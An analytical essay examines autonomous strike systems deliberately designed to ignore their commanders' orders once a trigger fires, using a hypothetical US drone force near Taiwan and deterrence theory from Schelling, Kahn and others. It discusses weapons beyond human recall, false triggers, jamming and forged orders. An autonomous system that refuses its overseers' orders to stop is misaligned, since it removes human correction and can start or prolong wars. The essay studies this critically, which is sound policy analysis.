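# Autonomous Strike Systems That Cut Contact with Their Commanders, and the Risk of Accidental War

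## What it means for a weapon to cut contact with its commanders

An autonomous strike system is a weapon, or a group of weapons, that selects and attacks targets without further human approval once someone switches it on. Part of the idea dates from the Second World War. The Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that Allied aircraft began dropping in May 1943, used hydrophones to home in on the sound of German U-boats. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) counts it as the first mass-produced US weapon with autonomous functions for engaging a target. Larger systems followed soon after the war, particularly in air defence.

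A weapon with severed contact is designed to stop accepting human orders at the moment it decides to strike. This makes a recall impossible, meaning that no human can order the weapon to stop between its decision and the moment its weapons hit. Most argument about such weapons concerns who approves an attack, rather than the narrower question of whether anyone can stop it after the machine has decided. Some may favor severed contact because others may believe a threat more readily when nobody can withdraw it. But a computer fault, or a large exercise that looks like an invasion, could start a war with no one able to halt it. No publicly known fielded US system works this way.

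The usual terms do not quite distinguish a weapon that nobody is watching from one that rejects an order somebody has sent. In 2012 Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by the human's place in a decision "loop", a scheme that Leys (2018) sets out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*. With a human in the loop, a person selects and engages the target. With a human on the loop, the machine does both and a supervisor can override it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts "without any human input or interaction", wording that DiNapoli (2026) still uses in *The End of the Loop*. A weapon can be out of the loop simply because nobody is watching it.

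The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, prefers to describe how a person and a computer divide the work, and it allows for that division to change during a mission. This approach better fits a weapon that cuts contact, because a human supervises the weapon only until the decision to do so.

### A hypothetical force near Taiwan

Suppose the United States posts several hundred uncrewed vessels and drones around Taiwan to attack any Chinese invasion fleet. Programmers have given them a trigger condition, a set of observations that the system treats as the start of an attack, such as forty or more escorted landing ships past the midpoint of the Taiwan Strait and heading for the island. The force takes orders like any other until the software determines that the condition has been met, and after that it accepts no orders.

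This force is hypothetical, but its setting is real. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator Initiative, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to deter China. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, published in February 2025, argued that the island's defence needs fully autonomous weapons able to finish a mission where communications are impossible. It estimated that such weapons were at least five years from operational maturity. Because of the risk of escalation, it expected Washington to hold them back in a blockade, which it considered China's most likely move. In that case, it said, senior officials would probably limit autonomous systems to jobs such as collecting intelligence or laying smart mines. Pettyjohn and Campbell's *Hellscape for Taiwan* (2026) also examines the island's asymmetric defence. All of this work concerns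 weapons that can fight when messages do not arrive, rather than weapons that reject messages.

### From switching on to impact

Much of the human judgement happens when commanders switch the system on. They choose the patrol area, the kinds of target, how long the force stays active and, above all, what counts as an invasion. If something happens that they did not foresee, the software will have to handle it with the rules it has.

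The system then monitors for its trigger condition. The wait can be short, as with the Phalanx, a gun on US Navy ships that a crew can set to engage incoming missiles automatically. It can also be long, as with Leys's example of the MK-60 CAPTOR, an encapsulated torpedo that sits underwater until it identifies the sonar signature of an enemy ship. The Taiwan force might wait for years. Throughout that time, its commanders can switch it off, bring it home or change the trigger condition, as long as their messages reach it.

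Severed contact, as defined, binds the president only from the trigger onward, which leaves a gap in the design. The president could still back down while the fleet was loading in port, or an hour before it reached the line. Anyone who wanted a threat that no one could withdraw at any stage of a crisis would have to cut the link much earlier, perhaps on the day of deployment, and nobody could then correct the force or bring it home.

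A weapon's decision may take milliseconds, too fast for a human to intervene, but designers can add a pause after it. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it and chose to trust it, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for operational commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. The exclusion covers weapons like the Phalanx, where waiting for a crew member's approval could result in the loss of the ship.

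An invasion fleet is much slower than a missile. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so ships travelling at 15 knots need more than four and a half hours to cross it. A trigger at the midpoint would still leave over two hours before the first landing. The defenders would like to hit the ships as early as they can, but there is time for a human to look at the evidence first. A designer who has the weapon cut contact is choosing to give up that time for human review.

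Commanders can sometimes recall a weapon even after its release. A drone with a working link can turn around, and some missiles can take a new instruction in flight. In a strike by several hundred vessels and drones, most of the force may not yet have fired when the first torpedo hits, so an order that comes too late for one target ship could still spare the rest. Cutting contact removes all these chances to stop the attack, including the chance to end it after it has achieved its purpose.

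### Four kinds of weapon beyond recall

Commanders can lose the ability to stop a weapon for quite different reasons, which discussions of autonomy often conflate. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen to a genuine order to stop if it reached the weapon one second after the point of decision.

Once a ballistic missile's engines have burned out, it coasts along an arc and no message can bring it back. But a person chose the target and ordered the launch, so the decision that nobody can undo is a human one.

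Communications are denied when jamming, distance or water prevents messages from getting through. A jammed drone would still carry out an order if one reached it. Swope (2024), in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, argues that the war in Ukraine shows how fragile such links are, since disruption leaves drones unable to receive orders. One remedy can look like cutting contact. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* describes drones that a human flies remotely and that switch to autonomous mode once there is a target, so that jamming no longer matters. The software in these drones completes an attack that a person began, whereas in the Taiwan example the software also chooses when the war begins.

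Losing contact with a weapon can do great harm even when its commanders didn't intend it. In one of Leys's hypothetical crises, the United States sends stealthy autonomous submersibles into the South China Sea with orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet, and each side then destroys much of the other's satellite communications. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. One of the submersibles, still out of contact, has not received word of the ceasefire and sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials admit that they cannot call the submersibles off until they rebuild their satellites, and China leaves the talks.

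A vessel that stops transmitting to avoid detection is a different case, because it can still receive messages and an order to stop would take effect. A stricter form of silence shuts off the receiver too. Leys mentions that commanders might insulate autonomous weapons from wireless traffic to keep hackers out, and adds that this creates new problems of command. While it lasts, this insulation is hard to distinguish from severed contact, but its purpose is to shut out the enemy and its timing is unrelated to a decision to strike.

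A weapon cuts contact with its commanders when its designers deliberately make it disregard orders that reach it intact and that it could carry out. Engineers might switch off the receiver, erase the codes that authenticate an order, or program the software to ignore the message. Each method shuts out the weapon's own commanders, which makes the weapon a commitment device, an arrangement that removes one's own later choice so that others believe a threat or promise.

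The Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", is the usual historical comparison, but it fits only partly. It was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack had incapacitated the Soviet leadership, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes it as automatic and largely irrevocable. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs a dead hand too. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, likewise allow that credible deterrents may need enough autonomy to act after governments have been destroyed. These designs are for cases where commanders are dead or out of reach, whereas cutting contact keeps living commanders who could otherwise reach the weapon from stopping it if they change their minds.

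### Where the idea appears in print

Leys gives the plainest published statement of the requirement in a spring 2018 article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal. He was a law student at Yale when it was published. He discusses the requirement in relation to Korea, not Taiwan, and does not recommend it.

He imagines a report to Congress that urges the Pentagon to replace American soldiers at the Korean Demilitarized Zone with robotic sentries. South Korea would accept the sentries but objects to losing the soldiers, because they serve as a tripwire, a force that is expected to bring a response if attacked. The soldiers could not stop a mass invasion, but their deaths would make it politically very hard for an American president to stay out of the war. Losing robots would not create the same pressure, so the American promise to defend South Korea becomes less believable.

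Leys describes two possible solutions. Military leaders could keep soldiers in place by persuading politicians and the public that the robots are useless except in support of soldiers. Or the United States could take what he calls a "doomsday device approach" and program weapons already in position to strike North Korean targets under a certain condition, such as a critical mass of North Korean troops crossing the zone. South Korea would have to believe that the United States would not call the weapons off, so Leys writes that programmers would have to set them in advance "to cut off all communication with US commanders" as soon as the software selects an attack. He warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could trigger the system and start a war when the crisis might otherwise have passed.

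The passage is an argument about what an automatic promise would require, with an objection. The promise is meant for an ally, but in the Taiwan example it would also be meant for Beijing, and the argument has to be stronger there.

Straub (2016) goes further in *Consideration of the use of autonomous, non-recallable unmanned vehicles and programs*, examining unmanned craft and weaponised software that nobody can call back, which states or others could use as a deterrent or threat. He compares them with mutual assured destruction and with the Japanese soldiers who fought on for years after 1945. Leys reads this as a swarm designed with no ability to communicate with its commanders, so no trigger is needed to cut contact. He adds that such a swarm is not the goal of programmes like CODE, a Pentagon research project on drones that work together when communications fail.

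Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, comes closest to the Taiwan setting. Sacks, a captain in the Marine Corps Reserve, writes about deterrence between the United States and China and imagines a naval blockade made up of autonomous weapons. The defenders have put the weapons into a permanent autonomous mode, in which they attack any foreign platform that comes within a set distance. "Permanent" suggests that the defenders cannot change their minds, but the outcome of the scenario depends on what the approaching side believes about the weapons, and the scenario does not cover what would happen to a late order to hold fire.

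### Accident and misjudgement

An accidental war starts with an error or malfunction, without any government choosing it. In inadvertent escalation, someone acts deliberately but does not expect others to see the act as escalatory. Sacks makes much the same distinction for clashes between American and Chinese autonomous weapons.

A false trigger is a decision to strike when no attack is under way. It can result from a malfunction or from software working as its programmers intended. If a faulty sensor causes the software to identify a fishing fleet as landing ships, the resulting war is clearly accidental. A military exercise is harder to classify. If China deliberately sends landing ships past the midpoint for training, the software correctly detects that its trigger condition has been met, and China has escalated inadvertently. Nobody in Washington chose to fire, but somebody chose the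 trigger condition, perhaps years before, and may have known that an exercise could satisfy it, so calling the war an accident understates that person's responsibility.

Cutting contact can also prolong a war even when the system correctly detects an invasion and nothing malfunctions. If the invading fleet turns back after its first losses, the drones will keep sinking ships because no one can tell them to stop.

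Governments might not be able to tell afterwards which of these had happened. In Leys's scenario with the submersibles, the fighting starts when an American drone classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air defence system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and their diagnostic logs, and each government accuses the other of provoking the war.

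## The argument that a threat is believed only if nobody can call it off

Governments can usually convince others that they would defend their own territory, but a promise to fight for another country is harder to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, wrote that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. Dissuading an aggressor from attacking a third party, usually an ally or partner, is called extended deterrence.

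Taiwan has long been an example. In 1955 the United States backed the island with a congressional resolution and a treaty. Schelling saw these as a public ritual by which the United States obliged itself to fight, because it could no longer back down without an intolerable loss of prestige. The treaty ended in 1980, and American governments have mostly kept their intentions vague since.

Suppose Chinese troops have begun to land on Taiwan. The American threat was meant to prevent the landing, so it has already failed. The president must now choose between war with a nuclear power and the loss of the island, and might reasonably prefer the loss. Chinese leaders can foresee this, so they have less reason to fear the threat. The president may still have meant it when making it. Schelling noted that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the moment came.

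Cutting contact addresses this problem. If the president has no choice left to make once the landing begins, the president's preferences no longer matter to Beijing.

### Removing the option to give way

The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other on a straight road and whoever swerves first loses. Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, described it as a sport of "youthful degenerates" and compared it to the brinkmanship of the governments of East and West. In the table below, the drivers are the United States and China in a crisis over Taiwan. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese.

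| | China gives way | China presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **United States gives way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **United States presses on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for most of the argument. Each side likes winning best, then a compromise, then backing down alone. War is far worse than any of these.

Each side's best move depends on what the other does. China does better to give way if it expects the United States to press on (−1 instead of −10), and to press on if it expects the United States to give way (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the United States. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which one side wins and the other yields, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which side wins.

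Without the row in which the United States gives way, China can choose only between −1 and −10, so it gives way. The United States does better with fewer options because it lost the option China was counting on.

A recall button brings that option back, because the president can stop the strike after it has started. If China goes ahead anyway, the president gets −10 by letting the strike continue and −1 by pressing the button. China foresees that the president will press it, so it expects 1 from a landing and −1 from staying at home. The American force no longer deters China, even though it may be as lethal as before. This version is also closer to a real crisis than the example of the two cars, since China would move first and Washington would be responding to a landing already under way.

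The best-known illustration of this argument is a driver in a game of chicken who pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. Writers often credit it to Schelling, but it comes from *On Escalation* (1965) by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Kahn defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", which The New York Review of Books also likened to chicken. He recognized that the trick can fail if the other driver isn't watching or has thrown out a steering wheel too.

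Schelling reached the general idea as a graduate student, and *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* quotes his early statement of it: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His standard example was an army that burns the bridge behind it. While the bridge stands, an enemy who sees it may keep advancing, hoping the army will retreat across it. Once the bridge is gone, the enemy must decide how to deal with an army that can only fight.

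He also borrowed the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which blames a collision on whoever could still have avoided it when the other party could not. In a crisis that both sides want to survive, he argued, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves this last chance to its opponent. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, did this by moving a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island under Nationalist control. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult. If China attacked, the troops would have to fight, and the United States would probably have to help them.

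Some governments have told their forces in advance to disregard an order to stop. Schelling cites a 1949 Norwegian directive that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to assume that any order to stop issued in the government's name was false. In April 1940 every Swiss soldier received an order stating that any indication that Switzerland would not fight, whatever its source, was enemy propaganda. Schelling thought that both were mainly for discipline and morale, but that such rules could also make resistance more credible, and could be "quite dangerous". They are probably the nearest human equivalent to a weapon that cuts contact with its commanders, although an officer who became convinced that an order was genuine could still obey it. Both rules also concerned the defence of the homeland, where few people doubted the will to fight.

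### Machines that answer an attack

Kahn took this argument to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a Doomsday Machine, buried deep underground and wired to a computer, that would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. It had much of what people claimed to want from a deterrent, since it was frightening and certain to respond. Kahn rejected it, objecting that nobody could control it and that a failure would kill far too many people.

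A few hundred drones aimed at an invasion fleet would be far less destructive than nuclear weapons, which may make them a better commitment device. Schelling observes in a footnote that tanks facing rioters are not very credible, because the harm they threaten is out of proportion to the offence. A bumper that automatically gives a small shock to anyone who touches it protects the tank better. The strongest case for cutting contact with drones defending Taiwan rests on the same reasoning. Beijing may doubt that an American president would start a nuclear war over the island, but it could more easily believe that autonomous drones would sink landing ships.

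Americans have also called for an automated nuclear response, but because they worried that a president would have too little time to respond. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that the United States may need a system in which the president decides beforehand how to answer each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, pick from the approved responses and direct the forces. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, while a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, a submarine-launched one takes about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave a president six minutes.

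They wrote that artificial intelligence was "no panacea" and set out three alternatives: forces that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, a policy of striking first on warning, and missiles placed near adversaries to shorten their decision time too. The idea still met sharp resistance. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and described himself as a strong supporter of military AI, answered "No. We do not". O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

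Lowther and McGiffin's article gives little support to cutting contact with a strike system as a way to protect an ally, even if everything it says about missiles is correct. It concerns a president who wants to retaliate but may run out of time, while the president in the Taiwan example has hours and may not want to fight.

### What tied hands cost

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can sink costs by spending money in advance that it cannot recover whatever happens next, for example on an overseas deployment. Or it can tie its hands by doing something that will harm it only if it backs down, such as staking its reputation on a public threat.

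Tying hands looks like the better option because a government is penalized only if it backs down, not if the threat works or if it fights. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that Fearon found a higher average payoff from tying hands for this reason, but also saw the danger of a state being locked into fighting after deterrence has failed. Severed contact is the extreme case, because nobody can call off a threat that a machine is already carrying out, whereas a president can still break a public pledge and take the blame.

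In Sawada and colleagues' model, a defender holds an object that a challenger wants, and only the defender knows whether it cares enough to fight. In one illustration, a resolved defender values the object at 3 and an unresolved one values it at 0.8. Either would win a war with probability 0.6 and suffer losses worth 1.5 from fighting it. War is worth 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 to the resolved defender and 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02 to the unresolved one. Conceding is worth 0, so the resolved defender fights and the unresolved one concedes.

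If the unresolved defender arranges to lose more than 1.02 by backing down, it will fight too, and the challenger has to treat it as resolved. This will deter many challengers. But in the same example, war reduces the challenger's payoff by 0.4, so attacking a defender who is certain to fight is worth 0.4 times the challenger's valuation of the object, minus 0.4. Any challenger that values the object at more than 1 will still attack, and the unresolved defender will be in a war it would otherwise have avoided by conceding. A Chinese leadership willing to accept almost any losses to take Taiwan would be such a challenger. If the United States would otherwise have backed down, cutting contact with its strike systems would commit it to war.

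A weak commitment can also lead to fighting. If the penalty for backing down is too small to deter bluffing, a defender unwilling to fight may make the same threat as one who is willing, hoping the challenger won't test it. The challenger knows this, so it sometimes tests the threat, and sometimes the defender fights. A strike force could have much the same effect if Beijing suspected it had a hidden recall button.

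Sawada and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit to a rule for how much it will visibly spend at each level of resolve. It does this before a crisis, when it does not yet know how resolved it will be, and it can still back down if the challenger attacks. Ordinarily, a resolved state has to spend so much that an unresolved one would not bother to imitate it. Under a binding rule, the two need only act differently, so the smallest visible expense is enough. When the defender is more likely than not to be resolved, the rule that requires the least spending has the unresolved defender spend and the resolved one do nothing, which reverses the usual meaning of the signal.

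The authors suggest that laws or algorithms could enforce such a rule. DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness, already ties levels of threat to prepared actions that an adversary can see. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned during the Cuban missile crisis that the Russians would know immediately if the United States lowered its alert. An automated system might issue warnings that set off costly measures, or use up ammunition without hurting anyone. The authors cite work by Schwartz and Horowitz to support the idea that people see automation as a commitment.

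In the model, this design leads to no more war than ordinary costly signalling, and it gives the defender a higher payoff than tied hands whenever the defender cannot tie them tightly. Hands tied very tightly still give the defender the higher payoff, so the results do not refute the case for severed contact. But they show that severing contact leads to extra wars in exactly those situations where the defender would otherwise have conceded.

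Under the proposed rule, a president who discovers in a crisis that the country lacks resolve would have to let an algorithm reveal this to Beijing while the landing ships were loading. The president would be strongly tempted to interfere. The algorithm would also have to measure a government's resolve, which seems much harder than counting ships.

### When the other side knows what the machine will do

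Sacks imagines an autonomous blockade, which puts the argument in a military setting. An aggressor approaches with crewed ships, and the defender warns it not to cross the line. The outcome depends on whether the weapons reliably do what the defender intends and whether the defender has convinced the aggressor that they will.

| | The defender has convinced the aggressor | The defender has not convinced the aggressor |
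|---|---|---|
| **The weapons are predictable** | Tripwire Deterrence | Single-Side Uncertainty |
| **The weapons are unpredictable** | Tripwire Bluff | Brinkmanship Deterrence |

Sacks considers Tripwire Deterrence the most stable of the four because neither side has much private information. Both know where the line is and what happens if a ship crosses it. Neither has to guess whether a captain or a president would have the nerve to respond, because the machine responds automatically. The aggressor can see that the defender is unable to back down, as in a game of chicken when one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

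Each of the other outcomes could lead somebody to misjudge. A Tripwire Bluff lasts only until the aggressor learns that the weapons are unreliable, which gives it an incentive to escalate before the defender fixes them. In Single-Side Uncertainty, the weapons would work, but the aggressor doubts it, perhaps because the defender tested them in secret. Under Brinkmanship Deterrence, neither side knows what the blockade will do. Sacks expects better training data to make weapons more reliable over time, and he recommends testing them openly so that adversaries can see that they work. He acknowledges that a rival watching the tests may also learn how to defeat the weapons.

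Not everyone agrees that predictability deters best. The Chinese military's Academy of Military Science argued in 2013 that deterrence is stronger when an adversary is unsure what to expect. Sacks concedes that an unpredictable weapon might deter an aggressor, but he thinks revealing a new capability may deter more than hiding it.

The stable corner of the table may also be hard to reach in practice. Engineers can test an autonomous weapon only against the situations they have thought of and the data they have, and real combat often falls outside both. Sacks points out that an adversary that understood this dependence on data would have a reason to feed the United States misleading data.

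The scheme also uses "predictable" narrowly, to mean that the weapons carry out their decision process as the defender intended. A blockade could do that perfectly and still sink a ship that crossed the line because its rudder was broken. The scheme describes how well the two sides understand the threat, not whether the line was a good one to draw.

### Whether Beijing would believe that the button is gone

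In a game of chicken, a driver can see the other driver throw a steering wheel out of the window, but nobody in Beijing can see that a piece of software lacks a recall command. The United States could hold an open test to show that the force strikes when the trigger condition arises, but this would not show that the force ignores its own commanders. It could also stage a test in which the president orders a halt and the drones carry on. Chinese observers would then know only that the force had ignored one order, which the Americans had wanted it to ignore. They would not know whether another code could stop the force, or whether engineers changed the software later.

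Chinese leaders would have good reason to suspect a secret override, because they can see why an American government would want one. It would seem to let the threat deter China while the president could still stop a mistaken strike. Chinese leaders may therefore assume that an override exists even when it does not. The United States would then run all the risks of severed contact without the deterrence that was supposed to justify them.

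Schelling wrote that a government would not be crazy to commit itself irrevocably to carrying out a terrible threat, provided that the other side understood the consequences and had control over itself. But he added that "it is hard to make it believed", because the Soviets would expect the Americans to think again and find a way to give them what Schelling's children called "one more chance". In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling granted that this might intimidate somebody, but he did not want American deterrence to depend on a similar ritual.

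He preferred a commitment that everyone could see. The American garrison in West Berlin, about 7,000 soldiers, was a tripwire like the one in Korea that Leys's imagined report would remove. Any Soviet officer could confirm that the soldiers were there, so they may make a threat more believable than a machine that an adversary has to take on trust.

Autonomous weapons may make threats more credible even if they stay in contact with their commanders. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) says that they let a military project power precisely and cheaply, which makes threats more credible without a large mobilisation, but warns that they also create new opportunities for unintended escalation. A president who risks drones instead of sailors may be more willing to fight, which would make the president's threats easier to believe.

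Even if Beijing fully believed in the force, the commitment would cover only the trigger condition. Schelling thought deterrence usually fails because somebody sees a loophole the defender has not closed, and he gave the Berlin Wall as an example. The West had a clear duty to hold its own sectors but only a vague one to the city as a whole, so when the Wall went up, the West could choose the less demanding interpretation. A system that waits for forty landing ships to pass the midpoint of the strait would do nothing about a blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island. China could also stop its fleet just short of the line and press the president to switch the system off.

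### A risk instead of a certainty

In the chicken game, a threat can deter China even if the president can withdraw it, so the game does not support the claim, made in the argument for severed contact, that such a threat is worthless. Let *q* be China's estimate of the chance that the president would recall the strike. Landing is then worth *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−10) to China, and giving way is worth −1, so China does better by landing only if *q* is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. With these payoffs, China would be deterred if it saw roughly a one-in-five chance that the president would let the strike continue. If winning were worth 5 to China instead of 1, it would land whenever *q* was above 60 per cent, so that chance would have to be about twice as high to deter it.

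Schelling called this a threat that "leaves something to chance". The threatener takes part in a confrontation that might turn into a war, rather than promising to start one. Neither side fully controls whether war follows. In Schelling's account, the West's threat over Berlin worked this way. The West had never specified what it would do after an attack on the city, and it threatened to begin a process that could quickly get out of hand.

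Severed contact is in one respect the reverse of this idea, though people sometimes describe it as an extension. When danger grows gradually, each side has time to see where the crisis is heading and stop. Under the Taiwan design, the automatic danger jumps from none to certain war when the fleet crosses the line. This removes the uncertainty that Schelling relied on and the chances to turn back that came with it.

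Leaders can create this uncertainty without a machine. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that a nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western hemisphere would require a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. This contradicted his policy of proportionate response, but Schelling found the threat "not entirely incredible". He added that even if Kennedy had promised restraint, a single missile might still have set off an all-out war, because governments find it as hard to guarantee their own moderation as to appear irrational on demand. A Chinese leader facing an American president with a working recall button would likewise have to allow for the possibility that the president might not press it.

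## The military reasons for silence

Engineers have reasons to build weapons that fight without contact apart from making American threats more credible. An enemy can jam a radio link, trace a transmission back to the weapon that sent it, or send the weapon false orders. Water also blocks most radio signals. Planners who want autonomous weapons for Taiwan usually cite these problems and seldom mention wanting a commitment device.

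### Jamming

A radio receiver can decode a message only if the signal is strong enough compared with the noise, and a jammer adds noise on the same frequencies. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If a jammer 10 kilometres from a drone transmits with the same power as a command post 100 kilometres away, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger when it reaches the drone. The escorts of a Chinese invasion fleet would have this advantage, because drones have to come close to the ships to attack them.

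Satellite signals are especially easy to drown out. GPS signals, for example, are very faint at the surface because the satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. An enemy can also aim noise at a communications satellite's own receiver, which can disrupt the link for everyone who shares it. The Belfer Center expects China to attack satellite links in both directions at the start of an invasion, and notes that Chinese doctrine prioritizes jamming GPS. It also reports that drones in Ukraine have become less effective since late summer 2024 as electronic warfare has improved. Ukrainian forces have gone back to steering some drones through a wire, which jammers cannot affect, but a wire is little use for a weapon that has to travel hundreds of kilometres.

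How hard a message is to jam depends on the energy behind each bit. A video link carrying a million bits per second divides its power among all of them. If the same transmitter sends only 100 bits per second across the same band, each bit gets 10,000 times the energy, and the link can withstand roughly 10,000 times as much jamming. An enemy could therefore jam a drone's video without blocking a short order to stop.

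### Giving away a position

Anyone who transmits by radio can be located. Two antennas a short distance apart receive the same radio wave at slightly different moments, and the difference gives the direction it came from. A second station elsewhere supplies another bearing, and the transmitter lies where the two lines cross. A one-degree error at 100 kilometres puts the estimate off by about 1.7 kilometres, which is close enough to send an aircraft to look.

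Short transmissions are harder to trace. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest placing small underwater drones off Taiwan that would warn of an invasion in brief bursts, giving only the time, the place and the fleet's direction. They also want Taiwan's mobile air defence units to move immediately after firing and to keep their radars off, because radar signals can be traced too.

A silent vessel may still be detectable. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission, describes a magnetic sensor that Chinese researchers have flown on a drone and that could help them find submarines. Horowitz adds that using it in the Taiwan Strait would take a huge network of sensors.

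### False orders

An enemy who can transmit on a weapon's frequency may also try to impersonate its commanders. False orders could start a war or make the whole force stand down just as an invasion fleet sailed.

The usual defence against forged orders is authentication. The commander and the weapon share a secret key. The commander's computer combines the key with the text of the order to produce a short code, and the weapon repeats the calculation and carries out the order only if the codes match. Each order also includes a number that is never reused, so that an enemy cannot record an order and play it back. A random guess at a 128-bit code has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right.

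Attackers may therefore try to get round the code by stealing the key, finding a mistake in the software or taking apart a captured drone. A force that waited near China for years would give them many drones to capture. Engineers can limit the danger from captured drones by using digital signatures, so that each drone stores a key that can check orders but not create them. They still have to protect the signing key at headquarters and write software without serious flaws.

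Cutting contact with commanders does not protect a drone from false navigation signals. If a counterfeit GPS signal causes a drone to miscalculate its own position, the drone may also wrongly identify whether a ship has crossed the midpoint of the strait.

### Why messages barely reach underwater weapons

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave passing through it sets up currents and loses its energy as heat. Physicists describe the loss by the skin depth, the distance over which the wave's field falls to about 37 per cent of its starting strength:

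δ = 1/√(π*f*μσ)

Here *f* is the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of water (about 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre) and σ is its conductivity (about 4 siemens per metre for seawater). With these values the skin depth in metres is roughly 250 divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz.

| Frequency | Typical use | Skin depth in seawater |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz | FM radio | 2.5 centimetres |
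| 20 kHz | Naval broadcasts to submarines | 1.8 metres |
| 76 Hz | A former US Navy system for deep submarines | 29 metres |

After ten skin depths in seawater, a radio signal has only about two billionths of its power left. An FM signal is effectively gone 25 centimetres down, while a 20 kHz signal can still reach an antenna several metres below the surface. But low frequencies carry few bits per second, and they need enormous transmitters because a 20 kHz wave is 15 kilometres long. A shore station can broadcast to a small underwater drone this way, but the drone cannot practically carry a transmitter large enough to answer.

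Sound travels much further through water than radio does, but at only about 1,500 metres a second. A message therefore takes 10 seconds to cover 15 kilometres and 100 seconds to cover 150 kilometres, slightly more than the narrowest width of the Taiwan Strait. Waiting for a reply doubles these times. In 100 seconds a ship moving at 15 knots travels about 770 metres, so nobody could steer a torpedo onto it by sound from that distance. The same delay matters little for a recall if the invasion fleet needs more than two hours to get from the midpoint of the strait to the coast.

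Getting the message through at all is harder. Seawater absorbs high-pitched sound, so a long-distance message has to use low frequencies, which carry less information. In shallow water like the Taiwan Strait, echoes from the surface and the seabed also overlap with the original signal. Horowitz calls undersea communication "notoriously difficult" and therefore doubts that China can make the ocean transparent with its planned network of sensors. The Chinese design includes buoys that could switch between satellite, cellular and acoustic links. American commanders could use similar buoys to turn a radio order into sound, for as long as the buoys survived.

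### What plans for Taiwan's defence assume

According to the Belfer Center's study of Replicator, jamming is likely to cut weapons off from distant computers as well as from their commanders. The weapons would then have to process sensor data on board, which uses power. In the study's example, a 20-kilogram drone with a 6-kilogram battery could fly for about 30 minutes and cover 25 kilometres while running its own AI software.

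The study doesn't treat contact with commanders as undesirable when it is available. The Switchblade 600, an attack drone that the Pentagon chose for Replicator, lets its operator call off its attack while communications are uninterrupted. In November 2024, the Pentagon picked companies to improve command and control of uncrewed systems and help those systems work together.

Pettyjohn and Campbell likewise plan for heavy jamming. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Pettyjohn and Campbell think the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States, because American forces based elsewhere would need longer-range drones, which cost more, and so would have fewer of them. In the outermost zone of their plan, 40 to 80 kilometres from the Taiwanese coast, commanders would know roughly where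 the Chinese fleet was but could not count on tracking individual ships. They would send drones, missiles and uncrewed boats to attack any ship these weapons met. In the last 5 kilometres, operators could see the landing craft and choose targets themselves, and if jamming then cut the link, the drone would still finish its attack.

This method wastes weapons. The paper calculates that 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles, flying without GPS or updates on their final approach, would damage about ten ships. China has more than 140 major surface warships, so Taiwan would need larger salvos or many of this size.

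Their plan is less dangerous than the hypothetical force described earlier, even though its weapons would attack any ship they encountered. It begins after China has bombarded Taiwan and sent its fleet across, so the people launching the weapons already know there is a war, and the software doesn't have to determine whether one has started.

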